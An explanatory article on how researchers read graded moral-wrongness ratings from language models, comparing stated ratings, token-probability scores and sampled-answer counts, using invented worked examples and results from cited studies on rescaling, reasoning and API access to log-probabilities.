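# Measuring a language model's graded moral verdicts: stated ratings, token probabilities and sampled answers

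## What is a graded moral verdict, and how can one be read from a language model?

A graded moral verdict is a judgement of how wrong an act is, not just whether it is wrong. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give graded verdicts when a prompt asks for them. There are several ways to get a number from a model, and they can give different numbers. A researcher can take the rating that the model writes (the stated rating), look up the probabilities that the model gives to each possible rating (the option probabilities), or ask the same question many times and count the answers (the response frequency). Each of these rules for turning output into a score is called a readout.

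### Why a verdict may need degrees

Breaking a promise to have lunch with a friend and passing that friend's secrets to someone who means them harm are both wrong, but hardly anyone would call them equally wrong. In *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, Hurka (2019) ranks murder as a more serious wrong than car theft, and car theft as more serious than breaking the lunch promise. He adds that a more serious wrong calls for more guilt and, other things equal, more blame.

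Some Stoics disagreed and held that all moral wrongs are equal. A philosopher today might say that an act is either permitted or not, which leaves no room for "more wrong". Hurka agrees that an act is either permitted or not, but argues that wrongs can still differ in seriousness, and compares this to height. A person is either over six feet tall or not, but someone who is six feet ten is well over and someone who is six feet one is only just over. In the same way, the seriousness of a wrong act is how far it falls past the line between permitted and wrong. It is less clear how to measure that distance. If a thief steals to pay a debt, and pays it, Hurka thinks the theft is no less serious, or not much less, but others would subtract the good done from the wrong. A rating of wrongness combines the answers to such questions in one digit.

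The example from here on is a person who agrees to something because someone else lied about it, and who would have refused had they known the truth. The model rates how wrong the lie was, from 1 (not at all wrong) to 7 (extremely wrong). Lies of this kind vary a lot in seriousness. In *Not What I Agreed To*, Tilton and Ichikawa describe four lies used to get someone to agree to sex. They find it natural to rank the four from most to least serious, and many people would call the worst of them sexual assault.

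A scale like this is usually called a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert, whose original version had five steps from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve". Strictly, the name refers to the total over a set of such questions, but most people use it more loosely. The words attached to the points are called anchors. The points are ordered, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 6 to 7. Anyone who averages ratings assumes that the steps are equal.

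### From a question to a set of probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or digits. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities together are called the next-token distribution. The software around the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

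The decoding method is the rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampled decoding draws one at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and higher ones spread it more evenly. Near 0, sampling is almost identical to greedy decoding. A rating from 1 to 7 is normally a single token, so if the model answers with only a digit, one pick determines the verdict.

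Whether the model answers with a digit depends largely on instruction tuning, the further training that turns a program for continuing text into one that responds to requests. Without it, a model shown a survey question may well produce another survey question. In other set-ups too, a model can put probability on words other than the wanted answers. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reads moral verdicts from how a model would finish a sentence about an act. For one such sentence, a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, gave evaluative words such as "acceptable" and "wrong" only 2 to 16% of the next-token probability. Adding text before the sentence to prime the model for these words raised their share to between 31 and 63%.

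Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The probabilities of the digits then depend on that reasoning, which differs from run to run. Reasoning first can change the answers a lot, at least outside morality. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked models for the highest tax a household should accept in return for cleaner rivers. Letting the models reason first, instead of asking for only a dollar figure, multiplied Claude Haiku 4.5's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

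### Three scores for one lie

Suppose a model must answer with only a digit, and its probabilities for the lie look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Rating | 1 to 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The stated rating is the digit that appears in the reply. Greedy decoding always gives 6. Sampling at temperature 1 can give any digit from 4 to 7, and more than half the time the digit is not 6.

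A researcher who reads the option probabilities gets the whole row. The most probable point, called the modal rating, is again 6. The average of the points, weighted by their probabilities, is called the expected rating. Here it is 5.65, which the model could not write under these instructions.

To measure the response frequency, the researcher asks the question in, say, a hundred fresh conversations. At temperature 1, allowing for chance, the tally should be about ten 4s, thirty 5s, forty-five 6s and fifteen 7s, with an average close to 5.65. At temperature 0.2, with the same underlying probabilities for the lie, the model would answer 6 in about 88 conversations and 5 in nearly all the others, and the average would rise to about 5.9.

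So in this simple case, at temperature 1, counting answers estimates the option probabilities, but more slowly than reading them directly. The counts match those probabilities less closely when the model can reason first, refuse, or reply in a paragraph that somebody has to interpret. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites work in which first-token probabilities differed substantially from generated answers, though the two agreed closely in its own experiments, where the model's reply nearly always followed the answer token.

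Recent studies use all three readouts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses stated ratings from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 7 ("completely acceptable"), generated at temperature 0.2. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5", or ten answers sampled at temperature 1 for models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

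That fallback is common because many companies do not reveal token probabilities, and it can lead a study to compare scores obtained by two different methods. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had models rate short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). For xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning ones, Kirgis averaged the three most probable answers, weighted by probability. For all the others, Kirgis averaged ten replies. The study's comparisons between companies are therefore often also comparisons between methods. That may do little harm, since the two methods should roughly agree when the model answers with only a digit, but readers can't tell from the scores alone whether they did.

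### What a difference between two cases can mean

The choice of readout matters most to researchers who want to learn what concept of harm or consent a model applies. They usually write two cases that differ in one respect and compare the scores. If the scores differ, they infer that this difference between the cases matters to the concept.

Suppose a second lie differs from the first only in that the liar stood to gain from it, and the model gives 5 a probability of 0.15, 6 a probability of 0.45 and 7 a probability of 0.40 (these numbers are also invented). The greedy stated rating is 6 for both lies, so a researcher who uses it will conclude that gain makes no difference, even though the expected rating rises from 5.65 to 6.25. The greedy rating can also exaggerate a small difference. When 5 and 6 are almost tied, a trivial change of wording can move it by a full point.

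The same puzzle arises with real ratings. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, gave eight models a story about a customer who buys an item only for the reward points. In one version the clerk lies about what the item is, and in the other about whether it earns points. Human participants had rated the customer's consent at 3.68 out of 7 after the first lie and 4.72 after the second. The models, each told to play a described person, averaged 2.08 and 2.42, a difference in the same direction but about a third as large. The models' concept of consent may be less sensitive to the kind of lie, or their ratings may bunch near the bottom of the scale for some other reason and hide a real difference. Arbel suspects that safety training compresses the ratings, but says that the study's design can't establish this.

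In a second question about the story, the models rated how much the lie mattered to the customer, and these ratings bunched at the top of the scale. For the lie about points, about 73% of the ratings were 7 when the models had no character to play, and 42% when they had one. A model that has already given a 7 can't give a higher rating to a worse lie.

### Reliability and validity

In the social sciences, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links random error to unreliability and systematic error to invalidity. A single sampled reply about the lie is not very reliable, since it could be 5 on one run and 7 on the next. The greedy reply is highly reliable, but it may not be valid, since a model that habitually answered 6 to everything would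 be just as reliable.

Something close to that happened in Alexander and Kling's study, which had models advise a household on whether to vote for a tax that would pay for cleaner water. Claude Haiku 4.5 said yes in all 600 runs of the first round, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. The answer was perfectly repeatable but gave almost no information about how much the cleaner water was worth. When asked for the highest acceptable tax, the same model gave median answers between $575 and $1,650, even though the household in that question was richer.

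There is no agreed table of how wrong each lie is, so a model's verdicts can't be checked against correct answers. Economists have the same problem when they value things that have no market price, such as clean water, and Alexander and Kling borrow their tests. These check whether answers change with things that should matter, stay the same when something irrelevant changes, and agree across different ways of asking. Alexander and Kling stress that answers that pass these tests are coherent but not necessarily correct.

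Validity also depends on what the researcher set out to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues describe how a researcher moves from a loose everyday concept to a definition, then to a scoring procedure and a score, and things can go wrong at each step. For example, Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, told 100 people about Ellen, who refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank, who lies to her about being married. Ellen agrees to sleep with him. On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the wrongness of Frank's behaviour at 85 on average and Ellen's consent at 77. Someone who took the wrongness rating as a sign that consent was missing would have wrongly concluded that these people thought Ellen had not consented. The same inference is no safer with a model.

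### A disposition to answer

A readout directly measures a disposition, a tendency to give certain answers to a certain prompt. The 0.45 on rating 6 describes what the model would do if asked in that way. It differs from the severity of the lie, since a model can be nearly certain that an act is only slightly wrong. Claiming that the model believes the lie to be a 6 requires a separate argument.

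Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models short dilemmas with two possible actions and estimated how likely a reply was to favour each one. They sampled replies at temperature 1 and averaged over six ways of putting the question. This likelihood is a more modest measure than the word "beliefs" in their title suggests. They caution that some surveys written for people assume a respondent with agency, and that researchers dispute whether language models have any.

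An experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows that an answer can look like a report of a choice the model never made. The prompt listed ten numbered options, told the model to choose one secretly, and asked it to reply only "DONE". Because the text up to that point was the same in every run, the model's internal state was too, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When asked later which option it had chosen, the model gave answers spread over all ten. When the researchers instead put a particular secret choice into the model's context, about 99.9% of the answer probability went to that choice.

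The spread from 4 to 7 in the running example could be of the first sort. The model may have only this distribution of answers, with no underlying verdict of 6, or of 5.65, to which sampling adds noise. A researcher who claims there is an underlying verdict needs evidence from beyond that one prompt, for instance that the model ranks the lies in the same order when the question is asked in a different form.

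## How is each of the three scores computed?

In the running example, a model rates a lie with a single digit, and its probabilities are 0.10 for a rating of 4, 0.30 for 5, 0.45 for 6 and 0.15 for 7. In real output, though, the rating may sit in the middle of a sentence, one answer may have several spellings, and some of the probability may fall on words that aren't ratings. Researchers handle these problems in different ways, and their choices can change a score more than a real difference between two lies would.

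### Finding the rating in the reply

The stated rating is the number the model gives as its answer. If the model replies "On a scale from 1 to 7, I'd say 6", a program that takes the first digit will record a 1 instead of a 6. Researchers usually ask for a fixed format to prevent this, but they still need a rule for replies that don't follow it.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had language models grade the quality of other models' writing. When the prompt set a format, they looked for the score where that format put it. Otherwise, they used the last position in the reply where valid scores had more than half of the probability. If they found no valid score, they recorded the lowest score, 1. On a wrongness scale, this rule would record every refusal as "not at all wrong". Dropping such replies seems safer, as long as the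 researcher reports how many there were.

Wang, Zhang and Choi sometimes wrote the start of the reply (for example "Rating A:") for models they ran themselves, and had the model generate only the next token. This makes a digit much more likely, but it also makes it hard for the model to refuse or qualify its answer.

### From raw probabilities to option probabilities

Software that reports token probabilities normally gives their natural logarithms, called log-probabilities, so a value of −1.02 means a probability of 0.36. Suppose that, after this conversion, the next-token probabilities for the lie are as follows (these numbers, like all the others about the lie, are invented).

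| Next token | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Option probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | |

The raw probabilities of the allowed ratings add up to 0.80, and dividing each one by that total gives the option probabilities. Without this rescaling, the weighted sum of the ratings would be 4.52 instead of 5.65, and the lie would look more than a point less wrong just because the model starts a fifth of its replies with something other than a rating. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier scoring method, G-Eval, for leaving this step out.

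*TrustJudge* describes a rescaling method that first turns the probabilities into logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, but the printed formula exponentiates the probabilities themselves. Following it literally would give the lie a score of 4.24. The ratings 1, 2 and 3 have a probability of zero, but e to the power of zero is 1, so they would get only a little less weight than the others. This may be just a misprint, but it would be easy to copy into code.

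Rescaling also hides the total probability that the model gives an allowed answer. A model that answers with a digit 80% of the time can get the same score as one that does so 2% of the time. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, the total for Llama-3.2-1B's evaluative words was that low, so the rescaled score describes only the rare cases in which the model would say something evaluative. The researchers raised the total by putting two fixed sentences before each phrase, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tire bad. However, the model's answer with those sentences may differ from its answer without them. With or without them, readers need to know the total as well as the rescaled score.

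Spelling variants also complicate scoring, because in many models "Wrong" and "wrong" are different tokens, each with its own probability. Suppose a model must call the lie wrong or acceptable, and gives 0.28 to "Wrong", 0.22 to "wrong" and 0.40 to "Acceptable". Greedy decoding produces "Acceptable", the most probable single token, although the model is more likely to condemn the lie, with a total probability of 0.50. A researcher therefore has to add up the variants' probabilities before comparing the answers. The moral circuits study went further and added up the probabilities of 14 approving words (such as "acceptable", "justified" and "good") and those of 14 condemning words. It used only words that were a single token in all its models.

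On a scale from 1 to 10, some models write 10 as two tokens, "1" and then "0", so the probability of "1" as the first token includes both a rating of 1 and a rating of 10. Suppose "1" has a probability of 0.20 and "9" has 0.80. Treating every "1" as a rating of 1 gives an expected rating of 7.4. But if "0" follows "1" in 95% of cases, the probability of 10 is 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, the probability of 1 is only 0.01, and the expected rating is 9.11. In general, the probability of a number is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, multiplied by the probability that the number ends there. This requires querying the model again for every first digit that could continue, which is one reason short scales are convenient.

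### One number from the whole row

The modal rating for the lie is 6, as before. The expected rating works out as follows:

4 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.30 + 6 × 0.45 + 7 × 0.15 = 5.65

The log-odds score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the condemning answers and the probability of the approving ones. It fits yes-or-no questions best. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 and "no" 0.10 when asked whether the lie was wrong, the score is ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20. The score is 0 when the two sides are equally likely and negative when approval is more likely. It has no upper limit, so a "yes" probability of 0.99 gives 4.60 and 0.999 gives 6.91. The score measures how much more likely condemning answers are than approving ones, which may or may not track how wrong the act is.

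One advantage of the log-odds score is that it needs no rescaling, because dividing both probabilities by the same total leaves their ratio unchanged. The moral circuits study shows why this can be useful. Its main score is the probability of the approving words minus that of the condemning words, without rescaling. If these are 0.02 and 0.06, the difference is −0.04. If they are 0.15 and 0.45, the difference is −0.30, even though condemnation is three times as likely as approval in both cases. For prompts on which the answer words get little probability, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* therefore switches to a log ratio. (It puts the approving words on top, so its sign is the reverse of the one used here.)

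A researcher can also compute a log-odds score from a rating scale, but must decide which ratings count as condemning and which as approving. If 5 to 7 count as condemning and 1 to 4 as approving, the lie again scores 2.20. If the researcher leaves out 4 as neutral, nothing remains on the approving side and the score is infinite.

The modal rating can hide a difference between two cases, as it did with the liar who stood to gain. It also hides the difference between the original lie and one that cost the person their savings as well.

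| | Original lie | Costlier lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 4 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Probability of 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Probability of 6 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Probability of 7 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Modal rating | 6 | 6 |
| Expected rating | 5.65 | 6.40 |

The model is three times as likely to give the highest rating to the costlier lie as to the other one, and the two expected ratings differ by three quarters of a point.

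Averaging ratings assumes that the steps between them are equal, and this assumption sometimes determines which act comes out as worse. Suppose one act gets a 4 half the time and a 7 half the time, and another always gets a 6. Their expected ratings are 5.5 and 6. But if the step from 6 to 7 were three times as large as the others, a 7 would count as a 9, and the first act would average 6.5 and come out as worse. The comparison between the original and the costlier lie doesn't depend on this assumption. The costlier lie is at least as likely to be rated at or above every point on the scale, so it has the higher average however the points are spaced.

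Another measure, which Wang, Zhang and Choi call the probability of superiority, compares two cases using only the order of their ratings, so it doesn't assume equal steps between ratings. It is the chance that a rating drawn for the first case is higher than one drawn for the second, minus the chance that it is lower. In the example, the costlier lie would get the higher rating about 59% of the time and the lower one about 10% of the time, with ties otherwise, for a score of 0.48.

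### Is the mean better than the mode?

*TrustJudge* proves that taking the mode loses information. Suppose one case has probability 1 − a on score s and a on a different score t, and another has 1 − b on s and b on t, where a and b are different and both below one half. The mode is s in both cases, but the means, s + a(t − s) and s + b(t − s), differ.

That is correct, but it doesn't show that the mean is the better score, since the mean loses information too. A model that always answers 5 has the same mean as one that answers 4 half the time and 6 half the time. Which summary is more useful depends on how models' answers are distributed in practice.

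One study had models score pairs of answers to the same question and also compare the two answers directly, then counted how often the scores conflicted with the comparison. Llama-3.1-70B's scores conflicted in 23.32% of pairs when they were whole numbers from 1 to 5, and in 14.89% when they were means from a finer scale. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 27.95% to 22.60%. Part of the improvement comes from ties, because whole-number scores are often equal and the study counts a tie as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner. G-Eval's version of the mean did almost as well, with rates of 15.77% for Llama and 23.18% for GPT-4o. In this test, using the probabilities mattered much more than the exact formula.

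A model's scores can agree with its own comparisons and still be wrong. Wang, Zhang and Choi instead compared models' scores with human preferences. They tested GPT-4o and three smaller models on two collections of answer pairs in which people had marked the better answer. One collection had 2,985 pairs. From the other, they used the 1,132 pairs on which the human judges were unanimous. In the simplest set-up, the model scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, and the answer with the higher score won. The model earned one point if the winner matched the human choice and half a point for a tie.

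Across models, set-ups and data sets, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. On the larger collection, using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B when the models scored each answer separately and without reasoning first.

The mean's gain over the mode came almost entirely from pairs where the modal scores tied, which were 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. In those ties, the mean picked the human favourite 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Where the modes differed, the mean did about as well as the mode. When the scale had 99 points instead of 9, GPT-4o's modal ties rose to 20% of pairs, while the mean, rounded to the nearest whole number, tied on only 3%.

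This is good evidence that the probabilities behind a single rating contain information about small differences. But the models were grading text, mostly for qualities like helpfulness and accuracy, not rating how wrong an act was. The probabilities might also reflect small differences between two lies, or they might mostly reflect the wording of the question. For moral ratings, the result is a reason to record the whole distribution when possible, but it doesn't show that the expected rating is right.

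### Counting answers

The response frequency is the easiest score to compute and works with any model, but it is subject to sampling error. In the running example, individual replies drawn at temperature 1 have a standard deviation of 0.85. The standard error of their average (its typical distance from the true mean) is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of replies, which gives 0.27 for 10 replies and 0.16 for 30. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 290 replies.

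With 10 replies for each lie, the costlier lie would nearly always have the higher average, but the size of the gap would be much less certain. The true gap is 0.75, and estimates anywhere from 0.1 to 1.4 would be common.

Rare answers are harder to measure. The original lie has a 10% chance of getting a 4, so about 35% of batches of ten replies would contain no 4. If 4 is the only answer on the approving side, a log-odds score can't be computed from the counts in those batches without some correction.

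At temperature 1 and without reasoning, the counts still match the option probabilities when some replies aren't ratings. Over many runs, the share of 6s among all replies approaches 0.36, the raw probability in the table above. If the researcher drops the fifth of replies that don't start with a rating, the share of 6s among the rest approaches 0.45, which is 0.36 divided by 0.80. If the researcher instead reads those replies and counts the ones that say something like "I'd give this a 6", the score from sampled answers can differ from the score from token probabilities.

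Some interfaces also apply a cut-off called top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach a given share of the total probability. If the model answers only with digits, a cut-off of 0.9 would remove every 4, because the probabilities of 5, 6 and 7 already add up to 0.90. The average would settle at 5.83, and collecting more replies would not correct for the missing 4s.

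### Free-text answers and several forms of the question

Counting also works when there is no single answer token to look up. A model can condemn a lie in thousands of ways, from "Yes" to a long paragraph about trust. Scherrer and colleagues defined a score for this situation, which they call the action likelihood because their questions offered two possible actions. In principle, it is the sum of the probabilities of every possible reply that expresses a preference for a given action:

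P(action | question) = sum of P(reply | question) over all replies that favour the action

This extends the idea of adding up the probabilities of "Wrong" and "wrong" to whole replies. Nobody can list all possible replies, so the researchers estimated the sum by sampling replies, using a set of rules to sort them by the action they favoured, and taking the share for each action. They also said they used sampling because the interfaces to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude did not provide token probabilities in 2023.

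Their second score, the marginal action likelihood, averages the action likelihood over several forms of the same question, because the form can change the answer. The researchers used three templates, which labelled the actions A and B, asked the model to repeat the action it preferred, or asked it to compare the two. Each template appeared with the actions in both orders, making six forms. They took 10 replies per form for ambiguous dilemmas and 5 for clear ones, or 60 and 30 replies per dilemma. If the true likelihood is 0.5 in every form, the score's standard error is about 0.06 for an ambiguous dilemma and 0.09 for a clear one.

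The result depends on which question forms go into the average and on their weights. Scherrer and colleagues weighted the forms equally, but point out that no natural distribution of them exists and that the analyst has to choose one.

The researchers dropped invalid answers, and if a form produced no valid answers, they set its likelihood to 0.5. Suppose a model condemns the lie 90% of the time in five forms and always refuses in the sixth. Its average is then 0.83. A model that refused in all six forms would score 0.5, the same as one whose answers were evenly split. The researchers also published refusal rates, which distinguish these two cases.

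Averaging the probabilities before picking an answer can also make a big difference. Wang, Zhang and Choi asked Llama-3.1-8B which of two texts was better, or whether they tied, once with the texts in each order. Accuracy on their larger collection was 56.7% when they took the most probable answer for each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the two sets of probabilities first and then took the most probable answer. If swapping the texts flips the model's answer, the two answers cancel out, but the averaged probabilities still show which preference was stronger. So with several forms of a moral question, it is probably best to average the probabilities and pick a single answer at the end, if at all.

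### When the model reasons first

Since the probabilities of the final digit depend on the reasoning before it, the overall probability of an answer is a mixture over all the chains of reasoning that the model might produce:

P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(y | x, r), summed over every chain r

Here x is the question, y is the answer and r is one chain of reasoning. The probability of the answer is the sum, over all chains, of each chain's probability times the probability of the answer after that chain.

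Suppose half of the chains focus on the harm to the deceived person and end at 6, while the other half focus on the liar's good intentions and end at 3. By the end of each chain, the reasoning strongly favors one rating, so the final digit has a probability close to 1. A researcher who runs the model once and reads that probability will conclude that the model is nearly certain, even though a second run has a 50% chance of giving a rating three points away. Only repeated runs show the split. The expected rating is 4.5, which no chain supports, so the researcher should report the two groups as well as the average.

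The variance in such a case is the average variance of the final digit within a chain plus the variance of the chains' averages. Here the first is almost zero and the second is 2.25, so the standard deviation is 1.5. The standard error for 10 runs is 0.47, compared with 0.27 in the original example. If token probabilities are available, the researcher can average the full distributions at the end of each chain instead of counting sampled digits. This removes the noise from the final draw, but there is little of it when each chain ends in near certainty.

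GPT-4o's scores were less spread out when it gave its reasoning first. On texts from the larger collection, the average standard deviation of its scores, on a range from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 after a short explanation. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that the model loses its initial uncertainty as it commits to one line of reasoning. With the mean as the score, leaving out the reasoning gave higher accuracy in 30 of 40 cases in which models scored texts. When models scored texts from the larger collection separately, leaving it out raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points with the mean and 1.4 with the mode.

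This doesn't show that reasoning makes models worse judges in general. The researchers generated a single chain for each judgement, by greedy decoding, so their mean after reasoning covers only one term of the mixture. They mention that they did not try averaging over many chains. They also used one prompt per set-up, and none of their four models was trained specifically to reason at length. Reasoning through a hard moral case may well improve a model's verdict, but a researcher would need to run the model many times to measure its confidence.

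The mixture measures the model's answer after reasoning. Switching off the reasoning measures something different, the answer the model gives when it has to respond at once. Both are legitimate things to study, but if people will use the model with reasoning on, the mixture describes what they will see.

### Which models still reveal their probabilities?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as Llama or Qwen, on their own machine can read the full distribution of token probabilities. Access is inconsistent across commercial models and has recently become worse in some cases.

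According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities only when the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so a researcher can only count their answers. Developers must also leave out the temperature and top-p settings when reasoning is on, so nobody outside OpenAI can choose these two models' sampling settings. The counts still show how the models behave at OpenAI's settings, which most users probably get.

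Access can be unreliable even where a company allows it. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. All of them returned the probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives often failed. A researcher can still recover part of the row of probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. In the running example, replies of 5, 6 and 7 would give their probabilities as 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15, but the researcher wouldn't know which answer the remaining 0.10 belonged to until a 4 came up.

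Google has given developers access to token probabilities, but some of its newer models reportedly don't return them. Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that developers could see the probabilities of the chosen token and its main alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. A developer later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had stopped working for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, with an error message that these models did not support it. Another developer, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither of Google's interfaces returned probabilities for Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

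As a result, studies that rely on option probabilities tend to use open-weight models, older ones, or commercial ones with reasoning switched off. Their findings may not apply to the strongest models in normal use.

### What a cut-off list does to the average

Interfaces that return probabilities usually give them only for the few most probable tokens. Researchers may keep even fewer. Kirgis, for example, kept only the top three tokens for some models.

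In the running example, the top three ratings are 6, 5 and 7, so the list omits the 4. Rescaling the remaining probabilities gives (5 × 0.30 + 6 × 0.45 + 7 × 0.15) / 0.90 = 5.83 instead of 5.65. The formula Kirgis prints doesn't divide by the total, so it gives 5.25. For the costlier lie, the top three ratings have all the probability, so both versions give the correct 6.40. The true gap between the two lies is 0.75, but it becomes 0.57 with rescaling and 1.15 without it. These errors could be mistaken for a difference in how much the cost of a lie affects the model's ratings.

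A researcher who has only the top three tokens can still work out how large the error might be. If the missing 0.10 lies on other ratings, which can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4, the expected rating is between 5.25 + 0.10 × 1 = 5.35 and 5.25 + 0.10 × 4 = 5.65, so the rescaled figure of 5.83 is too high. If the missing 0.10 lies on words that aren't ratings, 5.83 is right. A longer list of tokens shows where the missing probability lies, and *TrustJudge* collected the top 20 at each position. When nearly all the probability is on one or two ratings, the error is tiny either way.

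The ten-reply averages that Kirgis took for the other models are noisier for each question, but under plain sampling they are right on average. Kirgis used 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour, and if the standard error for each were 0.27, the standard error of the overall average would be about 0.03. Leaving out low-ranked tokens without rescaling, however, can only lower a score on a scale that starts at 0, so averaging over more questions doesn't remove that error. One company's models could look more lenient than another's just because they spread their probability more widely.

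## Does the probability of answering "wrong" measure how wrong the act is?

The probability of answering "wrong" usually doesn't measure how wrong the act is. Suppose a model must call a lie either "wrong" or "acceptable", and gives "wrong" a probability of 0.98. A reader could take that number as the severity of the wrong, the firmness of the model's verdict, or the share of people who would condemn the lie. These are easy to confuse because they often rise together, but one can be high while another is low.

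### A trivial wrong and a contested one

Suppose someone tells a housemate that it is her turn to do the dishes, knowing that it isn't, and she does them. Almost everyone would call this lie wrong, but hardly anyone would call it very wrong. Now suppose a doctor falsely tells a patient that an operation has no risks, because the patient would otherwise refuse it and die. Some people would say the doctor did the right thing. Others would call it a grave wrong, because the doctor took away the patient's choice about her own body. The numbers below are invented.

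| | Lie about the dishes | Doctor's lie |
|---|---|---|
| Severity from 1 to 7, according to people who condemn it | 2 | 6 |
| Share of people who condemn it | 98% | 55% |
| Share of rewordings that leave the model's verdict unchanged | 99% | 70% |
| Model's probability of "wrong" | 0.98 | 0.60 |

A researcher who treats the last row as a severity score will conclude that the lie about the dishes was the worse one.

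How firmly a model condemns an act can also differ from how much people agree that it is wrong. If a company trained its model to condemn all medical deception, the model might call the doctor's lie wrong 99% of the time while the public remained split.

Researchers who study people can ask about each quantity separately. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) recorded each participant's judgement and confidence as separate answers, and told some participants how much other people disagreed. A researcher studying a model often has only one number and needs an argument about what it measures.

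Some evidence suggests that repeated moral verdicts measure how firm a model's judgment is. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with nearly 30,000 altered versions. The more a model's verdicts varied when it saw the same story several times, the more likely an alteration was to flip its verdict. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, so the variation predicts flips, but fairly weakly. It also doesn't distinguish doubt from closeness to the boundary between wrong and not wrong. A model could be certain that an act is only just wrong and still flip its verdict after a small change to the story.

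### When could the probability carry severity?

A yes-or-no probability can measure how wrong an act is if it rises gradually as the model's view of the act gets worse. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) describes this relation with an S-shaped curve. The curve's input is the model's stance, θ, which Huang estimates from ratings without asking any yes-or-no question. The stance is the difference between how acceptable the model rates one course of action and how acceptable it rates the alternative. It ranges from −1 to 1, and positive values here count against the act.

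To derive the curve, suppose the model answers "wrong" whenever θ + m + noise is above zero. The shift m comes from the form of the question, for example a habit of answering "yes". If the noise follows a logistic distribution (a bell shape with slightly heavy tails) of width s, then

P("wrong") = σ((θ + m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Drawing one of two answers at random according to their probabilities is mathematically the same as adding logistic noise and checking the sign, so the noise doesn't have to be anything inside the model. The real assumption is that the log-odds score equals (θ + m) / s, and so rises linearly with the stance.

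The width s determines how much of the stance survives in the probability. With m set to zero, two values of s give these probabilities of "wrong":

| Stance | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.999994 | 0.99999998 |
| s = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

When s is 0.05, the probability mostly sorts acts into two groups. Acts with stances of 0.3 and 0.9 both get "wrong" almost every time. This saturation hides most of what a researcher would want to know about severity. When s is 0.5, the probabilities follow the stance quite well, although the model sometimes gives approving answers about acts it rates as very bad, which can look like a defect.

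The same probability can therefore correspond to different stances in different models. A probability of 0.88 corresponds to a stance of 0.1 in the first row but to 1.0, the maximum, in the second. Both situations seem to occur in practice, since Huang's fitted values of s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

Both s and temperature divide the log-odds, but s describes how a model's probabilities depend on its own ratings, while temperature changes how the software draws from those probabilities. Huang ran every model at temperature 1, and s still varied that much.

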